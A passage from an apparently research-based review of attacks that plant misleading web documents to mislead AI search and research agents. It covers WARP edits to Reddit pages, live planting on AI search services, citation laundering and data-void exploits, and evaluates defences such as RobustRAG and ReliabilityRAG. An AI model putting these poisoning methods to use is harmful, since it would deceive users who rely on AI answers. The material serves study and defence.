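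The timing of exposure had a large effect. When misleading documents appeared in the first set of search results, 40.5 per cent of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 44.2 per cent when the documents became available during later searches and 85.5 per cent when they appeared in the last set of results, just before the agent wrote its report. Early exposure gives the agent time to find evidence that contradicts or displaces a false claim. An attacker can't easily choose when an agent will find a page, but a page that matches the narrow queries an agent makes late in its research may have an advantage.

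The documents' position in the list hardly mattered. The adoption rate was 66.2 per cent when they came first and 64.5 per cent when they came last. A planted page may therefore only need to appear among the ten results an agent receives, which is easier than reaching the top.

### Recognising a falsehood and acting on it

The agents adopted conclusions that their own language models could identify as false. Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave each document to five models with web search and asked whether its central claim was real. They kept only documents that all five labelled misleading, and revised the others until they passed or the allowed attempts ran out. The five included all three models that later ran the open-source agents.

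The verdict was unanimous because documents were included only if all the models judged them misleading. It therefore doesn't show that the models would catch every misleading document, and a model that called everything misleading would have passed the same test. But the agents' failures can't be explained by documents that their models were unable to recognise as misleading.

The verifier was asked directly whether the claim in a single document was real, while the agent had a broad research question, many pages to read, and no instruction to check any particular one. The agent also worked from notes, because WebThinker compresses what it reads into a memory and drafts its report from that. In the cases the researchers inspected, misleading evidence from early searches resurfaced during the writing. Once a claim is in its notes, an agent may no longer question where it came from.

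Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the gap between judgement and action more directly in *Beyond Belief*, by having models judge a message and then act on it in the same conversation. They wrote 196 false notices, such as payment demands and announcements of changed schedules, and a genuine counterpart for each. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The models then received a user's request to deal with the notice, along with simulated tools for tasks such as making payments and sending messages. When models had rated a false notice 3 or lower, they still carried out the harmful action in 27 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

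Some of the failures may have occurred because the models were obeying a user's request to act, rather than because they trusted the notice, so the failures don't necessarily show that the models ignored their own judgement. Removing the direct request reduced harmful actions, but it also reduced legitimate ones.

Models also took harmful actions more often when they were not asked for a rating first, by 15 percentage points on average. For Gemini-3.6-Flash the rate was 48 per cent without the rating step and 29 per cent with it, while Qwen3-14B acted on 99 per cent of the notices either way. A test that begins by asking a model whether it trusts a source may therefore make the model look safer than it would be in ordinary use. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also found that when models had been trained on false documents, their answers to direct questions were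 a poor guide to their later decisions.

### The pull of a direct answer

Apart from any sign of authority, a planted document usually has the advantage of answering the question outright, while the genuine evidence may need piecing together. *DRNoise* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks whose correct answers appear in no single document. One task is to find which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time, which requires an agent to combine directories, certificate records and delivery logs. Two separate sets of records lead to the correct answer. The misleading version of each task adds only one document, such as a trade magazine's review naming another supplier, that directly gives a wrong answer.

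The table shows the accuracy of the four models that did well on the original tasks. The last column gives the share of each model's originally correct answers that changed to the planted answer.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with one misleading document | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
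| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell by 48 points in a different research agent, so the problem affected more than one system.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same false answer in different kinds of document to see how much authority contributed. They also replaced one set of records with a true report that gave the correct answer directly.

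| Evidence available to GPT-5.4 | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|
| False answer in an anonymous forum post | 54.3% |
| False answer in a trade review | 84.0% |
| False answer in an official audit report | 82.7% |
| False answer in a trade review, plus a true report that answers directly | 35.8% |

The forum post changed fewer answers than the trade review, but it still changed more than half of them. It was also worded more tentatively, so its low status may not explain the whole difference. The audit report did no better than the review. Making the truth equally easy to find reduced the switching rate by 48 points, a larger effect than either change of source. In this test, authority strengthened the attack up to a point, but much of the attack's effect came from offering a ready-made answer.

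This also helps to explain why low-authority documents worked so well on the open-source agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Many of the false conclusions were specific, quantified answers to difficult questions, and honest sources may not have offered answers as neat. There may also have been nothing to contradict the false claims. For example, if a software feature is invented, an agent may find no page saying that it doesn't exist.

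The false answer also led GPT-5.4 to search less. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it retrieved a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45, though it found at least one true record in every task. When the researchers put all the records into the prompt, the model answered every question correctly without the false document and 91 per cent correctly with it, so it could usually resolve the conflict once it had the evidence. But in two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, it gave the false answer after finding records that refuted it.

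*DRNoise* includes a simple mathematical model of stopping too soon. Suppose an agent has seen a false answer and needs *m* more steps to find the records that refute it. Before each step, it stops with probability *s* and gives the false answer. The chance that it never reaches the refutation is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If the agent has a 20 per cent chance of stopping before each of four steps, it gives the false answer 59 per cent of the time. Allowing it more searches doesn't help, because it stops before using them. An attacker can therefore benefit from choosing a question whose true answer takes many steps to establish.

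Stopping early isn't always a mistake. Most summaries on the web are presumably written in good faith, and checking every one against the underlying records would be slow. Let *r* be the share of direct answers that are correct, and assume that GPT-5.4 always gets the question right when the direct answer is right. Its accuracy, in per cent, would be

100*r* + 15.7(1 − *r*).

This exceeds its original accuracy of 81.7 per cent when *r* is above about 78 per cent. Trusting direct answers would then improve the agent's results on average, but leave it exposed on any question an attacker chose.

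### Instructions and second checks

If a model can recognise a false document when asked, an obvious defence is to ask it to check its sources. Zhu and colleagues tried this in two ways with DeerFlow. Before the agent began its research, they told it to treat retrieved information as unverified until it found reliable support. After the research, a second agent running on the same model searched for evidence on each of the report's main claims and corrected or removed those that lacked support.

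Without a defence, the three versions of DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60 to 76 per cent of reports. The initial instruction lowered this to between 37 and 57 per cent, and the second agent lowered it to between 20 and 58 per cent. Using both defences worked best for two of the models, and lowered the rate to 15 per cent for one of them. But for Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62 per cent with both, compared with 57 per cent with the instruction alone and 58 per cent with the second agent alone.

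The researchers suggest that the second agent sometimes undid the benefit of the first instruction. It searched the same pages as the original agent, so it could find the misleading documents again and treat them as support. Checking a claim helps only if the agent can find evidence that the attacker hasn't planted. On the open web, a second search for an invented claim may return the page where it first appeared.

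Specific instructions can work better than general ones. In *DRNoise*, a general reminder to verify the answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the misleading document from 12 to 28 per cent in a single run. Telling it to check summaries against individual records, and to prefer the records if they conflicted, raised accuracy to 67 per cent. However, that instruction described the weakness the test exploited. An attacker who knew about the instruction could plant false records instead of a false summary, which the experiment did not test.

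Warnings can also stop a model from doing legitimate work. Kanaan and colleagues found that a simple warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of their five models. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, harmful actions fell from 29 to 7 per cent, but completion of genuine requests also fell, from 89 to 48 per cent. For Gemma-2-27B, harmful actions fell from 72 to 52 per cent, and completion of genuine requests fell less sharply, from 99 to 92 per cent. A defence that looks excellent when researchers count only successful attacks may therefore block too much legitimate work to be usable.

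## Using the credibility of a trusted site or citation

Making a new document look credible takes work, and its unknown publisher may still raise suspicion. An attacker can avoid both difficulties by using credibility that others have earned. They can post on a site that AI systems already rely on, publish in a form that readers associate with research, or get a system to cite a trusted source for a claim it does not make. In each case, a check of the source's reputation can be accurate and still miss the false claim.

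### Adding text to a page that agents already use

The attack that Zhang and colleagues call WARP works because research agents keep returning to the same public pages. The researchers collected 176 questions in 11 clusters, each with many differently worded questions on one topic, such as cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software or finding Mexican food near Austin. They picked topics on which people value community advice and a manipulator could make money, so the results don't represent questions in general.

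Three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered the questions using Google results and the model GPT-4o-mini. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the addresses they retrieved led to user-generated content, which is text that members of the public can add to a site. More than half of it came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 clusters of questions, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 differently worded product comparisons. An attacker who adds text to such a page therefore doesn't need to predict how a user will phrase the question.

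The researchers' software intercepted each agent's search results. If a target page appeared, the software added a recommendation for a product, service or place that did not exist; otherwise it changed nothing. The findings therefore account for how hard it is to get a page retrieved, which many earlier tests ignored. Because the researchers posted nothing on the live web, the findings don't show whether moderators would have removed the text or whether the search engine would have picked it up.

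In the main test, the software added about 13 words to the excerpt, usually about 25 words long, that a search engine shows under a result. The target in each cluster was the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier, unaltered runs. A real attacker would have to use ordinary searches to estimate which page the agent retrieves most often.

| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
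|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Cited, if the agent retrieved the page | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Named, if the agent retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The top three rows give shares of all runs, and the bottom two count only runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 per cent as the rate at which reports cited the added text, but these figures match the bottom row, which is the rate at which reports named the product after the agent retrieved the page. The overall rate for naming the product is the retrieval rate multiplied by the bottom row, which for Co-STORM is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31 per cent. Altering three pages per cluster instead of one raised the overall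 rate to between 33 and 46 per cent.

Longer pages weakened the attack only slightly. When agents received whole Reddit threads, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of three threads per cluster, the position where an agent is most likely to cut text off. The added words made up 0.5 to 3.9 per cent of the text the agents retrieved. Reports still named the invented product in 30 to 53 per cent of runs in which an agent retrieved an altered thread, and in 18 to 31 per cent of all runs.

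Results also varied by subject. When the target page was retrieved, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 67 per cent of Co-STORM's reports and all of STORM's, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 30 per cent of Co-STORM's and none of STORM's. These figures come from small numbers of runs. For one cluster, on weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved the target page.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements realised they were facing such attacks and changed their rules. The researchers then ran 460 questions from similar communities through Co-STORM. The agent retrieved altered text for 21.5 per cent of the questions and named a nonexistent compound in 10 per cent of its reports. Moderation may catch some of these posts, but it can be slow. Zhang and colleagues note that one editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote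 hundreds of fake articles on Russian history, which went unnoticed for more than a decade.

The experiment can't separate the effect of Reddit's reputation from that of its visibility, because the researchers did not try the same words on an obscure site. The page's standing did help by placing it high in the search results. The page would probably also pass a reputation check for the same reasons Google ranks it highly, since such a check rates the site and not the person who added the text.

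### The cost of blocking public posts

An agent can stop the attack by refusing to read sites that accept public contributions. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, blocking eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The agent did not search more to make up for the loss. It retrieved an average of 10.2 web addresses per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9.

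Blocking lowered the measured quality of the reports only slightly. A language model graded them from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of how much the sources differed fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but a drop of 0.04 points is weak support for this. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, so the loss of ordinary users' first-hand experience might not show up in them. That is plausible, and a test with human readers who need practical advice could settle it. Blocking might also lower quality more for OmniThink, which retrieves fewer pages than Co-STORM.

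Blocking sites of this kind would be harder for commercial AI search services, which depend on them more heavily. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, examined ten such services, four focused on the English-language web and six on the Chinese-language web. On average, 8.2 of the ten sites that each service cited most let ordinary people publish. Blocking all such sites would remove most of a typical service's top sources, including many pages written by the sites' own staff or by established organisations.

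Less drastic filters did not work in the WARP tests. One common filter discards text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. It catches garbled text that software has optimised to fool a retriever. But the planted recommendations were more predictable than genuine Reddit posts, so the filter would have discarded the genuine posts first.

The researchers also found that a finished report with a planted recommendation resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions in the cluster resembled one another. Because the attack changed only a sentence or two, a filter looking for odd reports would have little to find. Asking a language model to inspect every public post would increase the number of model calls by 7 to 11 per cent, but the researchers give no figure for how many planted posts it would catch.

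### How displayed sources guide an attacker

AI search services show their sources so that readers can check them. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that this also shows attackers where to publish. An attacker can ask the service a question and pick out the cited sites that accept contributions, such as LinkedIn, Reddit or Wikipedia. The attacker can also study the cited pages for wording that may have helped them get selected.

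The researchers automated the second step. A language model splits the question into key phrases and works out how each retrieved page deals with them. It then writes false documents that cover the same phrases in natural prose and present the correct answer as out of date. In offline tests with GPT-4o on a set of general knowledge questions, five such documents per question cut accuracy from 48–58 per cent, depending on the retriever, to 15–17 per cent. On medical questions, accuracy fell from about 84 per cent to 37–52 per cent. The system retrieved only five documents per question, and on average about four of them were false, which left little room for honest evidence.

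Studying the wording of the displayed pages added little to the attack's success. When Llama 3.1 answered the questions, leaving out that step lowered the success rate by 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points. The site names are therefore the more useful information in a list of sources.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Choi and colleagues also tested their attack on the live web. In a pilot study, they published a profile of a fictional person on LinkedIn and Wikipedia, and both ChatGPT and Perplexity used it in their answers. They then chose questions that both services answered correctly and published false documents about those questions. The table shows how often the services cited a false document and how often their answers were still correct.

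| Subject | ChatGPT cited it | ChatGPT correct | Perplexity cited it | Perplexity correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional people | 75% | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| Rare species | 25% | 75% | 100% | 30% |
| Everyday questions | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Product reviews | 10% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

These percentages are rough, because the researchers used five questions per target for the first two subjects and ten for the others. They still suggest that an attack is easier when a service has little other information to use. ChatGPT resisted attacks well on familiar subjects, which Choi and colleagues attribute to its greater reliance on what the model learned in training. In one case, a false notice about a change in tax rules led Perplexity to tell users they could no longer claim for a health-tracking ring.

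Hiding an agent's sources would not solve the problem, because the attacker in the WARP study finds suitable pages with an ordinary search engine and never looks at the agent's citations. It would also deprive readers of their easiest way to notice that a medical or financial claim came from a stranger's post.

### An invented concept on ten search services

In spring 2026 Liu and colleagues ran a larger test on ten live services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search and Grok. They first put the same questions to all ten and collected 17,211 citations. Each service relied heavily on a few sites, with its top 20 receiving between 20.5 and 70.8 per cent of its citations. Reliability doesn't fully explain these preferences. Wenxin, a Chinese service owned by Baidu, gave 24.4 per cent of its citations to Baidu's own sites, 13.7 times the share those sites received from the other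 services.

The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites connected with frequently cited addresses. Fifteen had only low or medium barriers to both, and most reviewed new posts within minutes. Reddit was one of the harder sites, because new users must earn reputation points before they can post freely and many communities are strict about deleting posts. Planting a comment there may therefore take more effort than the WARP experiment implies.

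For the main experiment, the researchers wrote about an invented concept that none of the services had information about. They put one article on each of nine sites that the services often cited. Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited at least one of the articles. The researchers did the same for an invented product and for an opinion on a widely discussed subject. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer.

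| Subject of the articles | Services that cited them | Later answers that cited them | Later answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover answers only from the day a service first cited an article on that subject, and they exclude services that never did. Across all three subjects and the whole week, services cited the articles in 17.5 per cent of answers and repeated planted details in 7.5 per cent. Services often cited the articles on the invented product without repeating anything distinctive from them, so a citation doesn't mean that the service adopted the content.

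An invented concept is the easiest case because no honest page contradicts it. Researchers call such a gap in the available information a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes how an attacker could create one by spreading a new term among the people they want to mislead. When those people ask a chatbot about the term, it can find only the attacker's definition. Few people would ask about the concept if the attacker didn't spread the term first. The product was also invented, but people were asking for recommendations, so it had to compete with real products.

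Another part of the study comes close to isolating the effect of the site. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of articles about little-known places, with the same structure and length in each pair. They published both articles in a pair at the same time, one on a site that the services often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the frequently cited site was the first to appear in an answer. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear at all, and 40 posts on a blog that the researchers hosted themselves got no citations within a week. Search engines may index popular sites sooner, so the result doesn't prove that the services trusted those sites more. An attacker benefits either way, because one article on a frequently cited site was more effective than dozens elsewhere.

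The researchers deleted all the articles on the eleventh day, but the Chinese service Doubao was still citing those on the invented concept four days later. The content of a false page may therefore stay in circulation for a while even if the site takes the page down promptly.

The researchers also bought this kind of placement from a marketing firm. For $14, the firm published 13 posts about a fictitious medical imaging technique on five Chinese sites within 28 minutes. It used existing accounts that had posted on unrelated subjects, so checking their age would not have exposed them. Within an hour of delivery, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its planted details. A single purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed, but it does show that an attacker needs neither technical skill nor much money.

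### A fake disease in the form of research

A document can also gain credibility from its type of publication. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which they attributed to computer screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before other experts have reviewed them), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*.

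The team made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. The fictitious lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* lists the invented funders, including the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

By April 2024, major chatbots were describing the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it intriguing and relatively rare, Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, for which the team's own pages were probably the only material available. Others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. These are more worrying because someone with a genuine complaint might ask such a question, and real conditions could have explained the symptoms.

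*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted their paper after the hoax became known, and the preprint server took down the two preprints.

Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that preprints carried so much weight. The case is only limited evidence that they did, because the team also published the blog posts and didn't run a comparison without the preprints. Someone could measure the effect of the format by describing one invented disease only on blogs and a similar one only in preprints. The published accounts also don't establish whether the chatbots learned about the disease in training or through a web search. Still, the format probably helped, since Zhu and colleagues found that research papers were the most effective style for misleading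 research agents.

Checking the preprint server's reputation would not have helped, since most of its papers presumably come from real researchers describing real work. The server's operators don't vouch for the papers' conclusions. Looking up the lead author or reading the acknowledgements would have exposed the hoax in minutes.

The paper in *Cureus* would have made a reputation check even less useful. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used fixed scores that give a blog a weight of 0.50 and a peer-reviewed article 0.95. With those scores, the same false claim would have counted almost twice as much once the journal published it, even though nobody had added any evidence. The paper cited the preprints, so anyone who traced its citations back would have reached the same invented author.

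### Citing a trusted source for a false answer

An attacker can exploit a source that has no false statements and that they cannot edit. Citation laundering, which Guo tested with the CiteShade attack, makes a model cite such a source for a false answer. Each test question came with two documents containing genuine evidence and a third written by the attacker. The attacker wanted the model to cite one of the genuine documents. That document was relevant to the question and supported the correct answer, which makes the false citation look natural.

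Citation laundering works only if the system retrieves the attacker's text, the model gives the false answer, and the model attributes that answer to the trusted source. The first two conditions apply to any attack that uses a poisoned document.

As in PoisonedRAG, a language model writes the false passage, here in the style of an encyclopedia, and software checks that it works. To control the citation, the attacker's document mentions the trusted source beside the false answer, because language models tend to copy a source label that already stands next to a claim. Models also cite documents in some positions more often than others. Without any attack, the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited the second document in 25 per cent of its answers and the first in only 6 per cent, so Guo put the trusted source second. In the main tests, Guo supplied the documents directly, so the attack did not depend on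 retrieval. In a separate test with a collection of about 500 documents, a standard retriever placed the attacker's passage in the top five for 97 per cent of questions.

Guo's figure of 68 per cent false answers, up from 1 per cent without an attack, comes from 100 questions put to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and counts every answer that contained the attacker's claim, whatever source the model cited. Controlling the citation was evidently harder, since the model both gave the false answer and cited the trusted source in only 13 per cent of cases. Without the mention of the trusted source and the favourable position, the passage still produced a false answer 55 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of all answers were false and cited the trusted source.

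The table shows the results for all six models, in order of how often they cited the trusted source when there was no attack.

| Model | Cited the trusted source without an attack | False answers under attack | False answers that cited the trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% |
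| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% |

Guo concludes that models which cite more readily are more vulnerable. Qwen2-VL-2B clearly fits this pattern, since it hardly ever cites anything and so can't launder a citation. The pattern doesn't hold among the other five models. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source far more often than Gemma-4 did, but under attack it laundered far fewer citations. How closely a model follows cues in a document may matter as much as how readily it cites. All six are small models, and larger commercial ones may behave differently.

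In this attack the cited source deserves its good reputation, so a higher credibility score only makes the false answer look better supported. Checking whether the source supports the claim would make more sense. Guo gave this task to a second language model, which rejected most of the laundered citations but also 59 per cent of the citations in ordinary answers. Many of its mistakes involved sentences that named a source but made no claim.

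Guo's deeper objection is that this check examines only the cited source, so it can't reveal which document caused the answer. But a citation is wrong if its source doesn't support the claim, whatever caused the answer. A more accurate checker could therefore protect readers by removing laundered citations, even without identifying the attacker's document, though it would leave the false answer in place.

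### Finding the document behind an answer

To find the document responsible, Guo deletes the sources one at a time and measures how the model's answer changes. The influence of source *i* is

Δ<sub>*i*</sub> = KL(*P*<sub>all</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>without *i*</sub>),

where *P*<sub>all</sub> is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible answers when it has every source, and *P*<sub>without *i*</sub> is the same after the deletion. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is zero if the deletion changes nothing and grows as the probabilities move apart. The calculation ignores the source labels in the answer, so it measures influence on the content alone.

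If a citation is honest, the cited source should be the one with the most influence. Guo therefore calculates a gap:

gap = largest Δ − Δ of the cited source.

Suppose deleting the attacker's document changes the answer by 4.0 and deleting the cited source changes it by 0.5. The gap of 3.5 suggests that the model is crediting the wrong document.

A related measure is how much less likely the false answer becomes when each document is removed. Guo applied it to successful attacks with five simpler versions of the method. The attacker's document always had the most influence. Removing it typically made the false answer between 50 and 120 times less probable, while removing either of the other documents made almost no difference.

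The results for the full attack are less clear-cut. Among the 13 laundered citations on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the attacker's document had the largest Δ in only five cases and the cited source in seven. By Guo's definition, those seven citations are honest, and the laundering rate drops from 13 to 5 per cent.

This definition is questionable. In these cases, the cited source supported the correct answer and contained no evidence for the false one, so deleting it could greatly change the model's probabilities even if it had never made the false answer more likely. A reader who trusts the citation is misled in all 13 cases.

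The defence built on this test flags an answer if the gap exceeds a threshold. Guo sets the threshold in advance so that about 95 per cent of answers pass when there is no attack. For a flagged answer, the system deletes the most influential source and has the model try again. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this reduced laundering from 13 to 7 per cent but wrongly flagged 15.2 per cent of answers with citations. It worked better against a cruder attack that openly told the model what to answer and cite, reducing laundering from 13 to 3 per cent with 6.4 per cent false alarms. The second attempt restored the correct answer in roughly 40 per cent of flagged cases.

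The method needs one extra run of the model for every source. Three documents require four runs instead of one, and a research agent with 50 sources would need 51. The method also depends on a model normally citing the document that influenced it most. Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini often don't, even when nobody is attacking them. For these models, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging honest answers caught no laundering, and a threshold of zero produced false alarms in 28 to 45 per cent of cases.

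An attacker who knows about the defence can also work around part of it. Guo tested a version in which the attacker's document quotes the opening sentence of the trusted source, which gives that source some real influence over the answer. The defence still caught 43 per cent of laundered citations, compared with 46 per cent without the quotation. But the quotation made the model cite the trusted source more often, so laundering rose from 13 to 21 per cent without the defence and from 7 to 12 per cent with it.

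## Agreement between sources as a defence, and how it is faked

An attacker who adds a sentence to one popular page doesn't change the other pages on the subject, so a system can compare sources and prefer the answer that most of them support. This defence can come with a mathematical guarantee, but only if the attacker controls a limited part of the evidence and the sources that agree reached their answers independently.

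### Answering from each document separately

Standard RAG puts all retrieved documents into one prompt, where a single planted document can affect how the model reads the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which keeps the documents apart.

1. The system retrieves ten passages, and the language model answers the question from each passage alone.
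2. The system discards every answer that amounts to "I don't know".
3. It extracts the keywords from each remaining answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. A passage can add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word.
4. It drops the rare keywords and gives the rest to the model, which writes the final answer without seeing the passages again.

For short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. With ten answers the minimum is two, so a keyword that comes from only one planted passage is dropped before the last step. Two planted passages that produce the same keyword can get it to the last step, though it still has to compete with the keywords from honest passages. If only five passages produce an answer, the minimum drops to one, and a single planted passage is enough.

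Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a long text, so RobustRAG has another version that combines the passages while the model is writing. For each passage separately, the model calculates the probability of every possible next word, and the system adds up each word's probabilities across the passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. If the leading word is not far enough ahead of the second, the system can use the word that the model would have chosen without any documents.

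The guarantee is easiest to see for multiple-choice questions, where RobustRAG simply takes a vote. Suppose an attacker can plant *k*′ passages. The attacker's best move is to give all *k*′ votes to the runner-up, so the correct answer is safe if, among the honest passages,

votes for the correct answer − votes for the runner-up > *k*′.

With nine honest passages and one planted, a lead of five votes to three is safe, but a lead of five to four is not. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the question and every detail of the system and can put any text in the planted passage.

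Researchers can calculate the share of questions that the system will get right whatever the attacker writes by checking this condition, or its equivalent for keywords and probabilities. The table shows the results for the model Llama 2 when one passage in ten is planted. The first three rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last is a quality score out of 100.

| Task | Standard RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed under attack |
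|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| Biographies (keyword version) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The last column is a lower bound, and actual attacks did less damage. When Xiang and colleagues planted a passage of the kind used in PoisonedRAG, the keyword version of RobustRAG still answered 64 per cent of the RealtimeQA short-answer questions correctly, while standard RAG answered 9 per cent correctly. The attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time against RobustRAG and 76 per cent against standard RAG.

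RobustRAG loses little accuracy on short answers but nearly ten points on biographies. Combining probabilities instead of keywords cut that loss to 1.2 points but lowered the guaranteed score to 38.8. In timing tests with another model, answers took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as with standard RAG. The method suits questions that a single passage can answer, and Xiang and colleagues leave questions that combine facts from several passages to future work. The guarantee no longer holds when half of the ten passages are planted.

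### Using search rank as a sign of reliability

Xiang and colleagues ignored each passage's position in the search results because attackers can manipulate it. But Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that the ranking is useful evidence, because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation, which makes the top positions harder to obtain than the lower ones.

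Their system also begins by answering the question from each document separately. A small language model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system looks for the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, which is a maximum independent set in a graph that links conflicting documents. If documents 1, 2 and 3 form such a group and so do documents 1, 2 and 5, the system picks the first because document 3 ranks higher. The main model then reads the chosen documents in full and answers the question.

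ReliabilityRAG works much better than RobustRAG for long answers because the model reads whole documents at the end. GPT-4o-mini's biographies scored 80.1 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG, 81.0 with standard RAG and 61.2 with RobustRAG. Planting a hidden command in the lowest-ranked of ten documents reduced the score to 9.8 with standard RAG, but only to 79.0 with ReliabilityRAG. Most of the published figures come from tests of hidden commands, though Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted falsehoods.

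If the system detects contradictions perfectly and the attacker controls fewer than half of the documents, the system selects exactly the honest ones. For an imperfect detector, Shen and colleagues prove that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the chance of selecting a planted one shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

This theorem requires demanding conditions. With *m* honest documents, the chance that the detector wrongly finds a contradiction between two of them must be below 1/(2*m*). That is about 6 per cent for eight honest documents and 0.6 per cent for eighty, so adding documents helps only if the detector also improves. Honest sources sometimes contradict each other, especially on disputed questions. The proof also assumes that the detector's errors are independent, but wording that hides a contradiction with one honest answer may well hide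 contradictions with the others.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

A page's search rank is at best indirect evidence of its accuracy. Hwang and colleagues instead estimate each source's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Researchers call this approach truth discovery, because the algorithm works out which sources are reliable and which answers are true at the same time. Their system, RA-RAG, adapts a method for combining the judgements of online workers:

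1. Software turns statements in the sources' documents into test questions.
2. The language model answers each question once for every source, using only that source's documents. The system replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the system provisionally accepts the answer with the most weight behind it.
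4. A source's estimated reliability, *w*, is the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, leaving out "I don't know".
5. With *N* sources, each source's new weight is *Nw* − 1. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

When there are nine sources, a source that agrees with the accepted answers 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that agrees 10 per cent of the time gets −0.1.

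Hwang and colleagues tested this on nine artificial sources. Reliable sources were right 90 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 10 per cent, and each source covered 60 per cent of the questions. The system estimated reliability from 200 questions and then answered 1,400 others. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions with Llama 3.

| Unreliable sources out of nine | Equal votes | RobustRAG | RA-RAG | Weights from true reliability |
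|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 67.6% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 54.0% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 36.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 20.1% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

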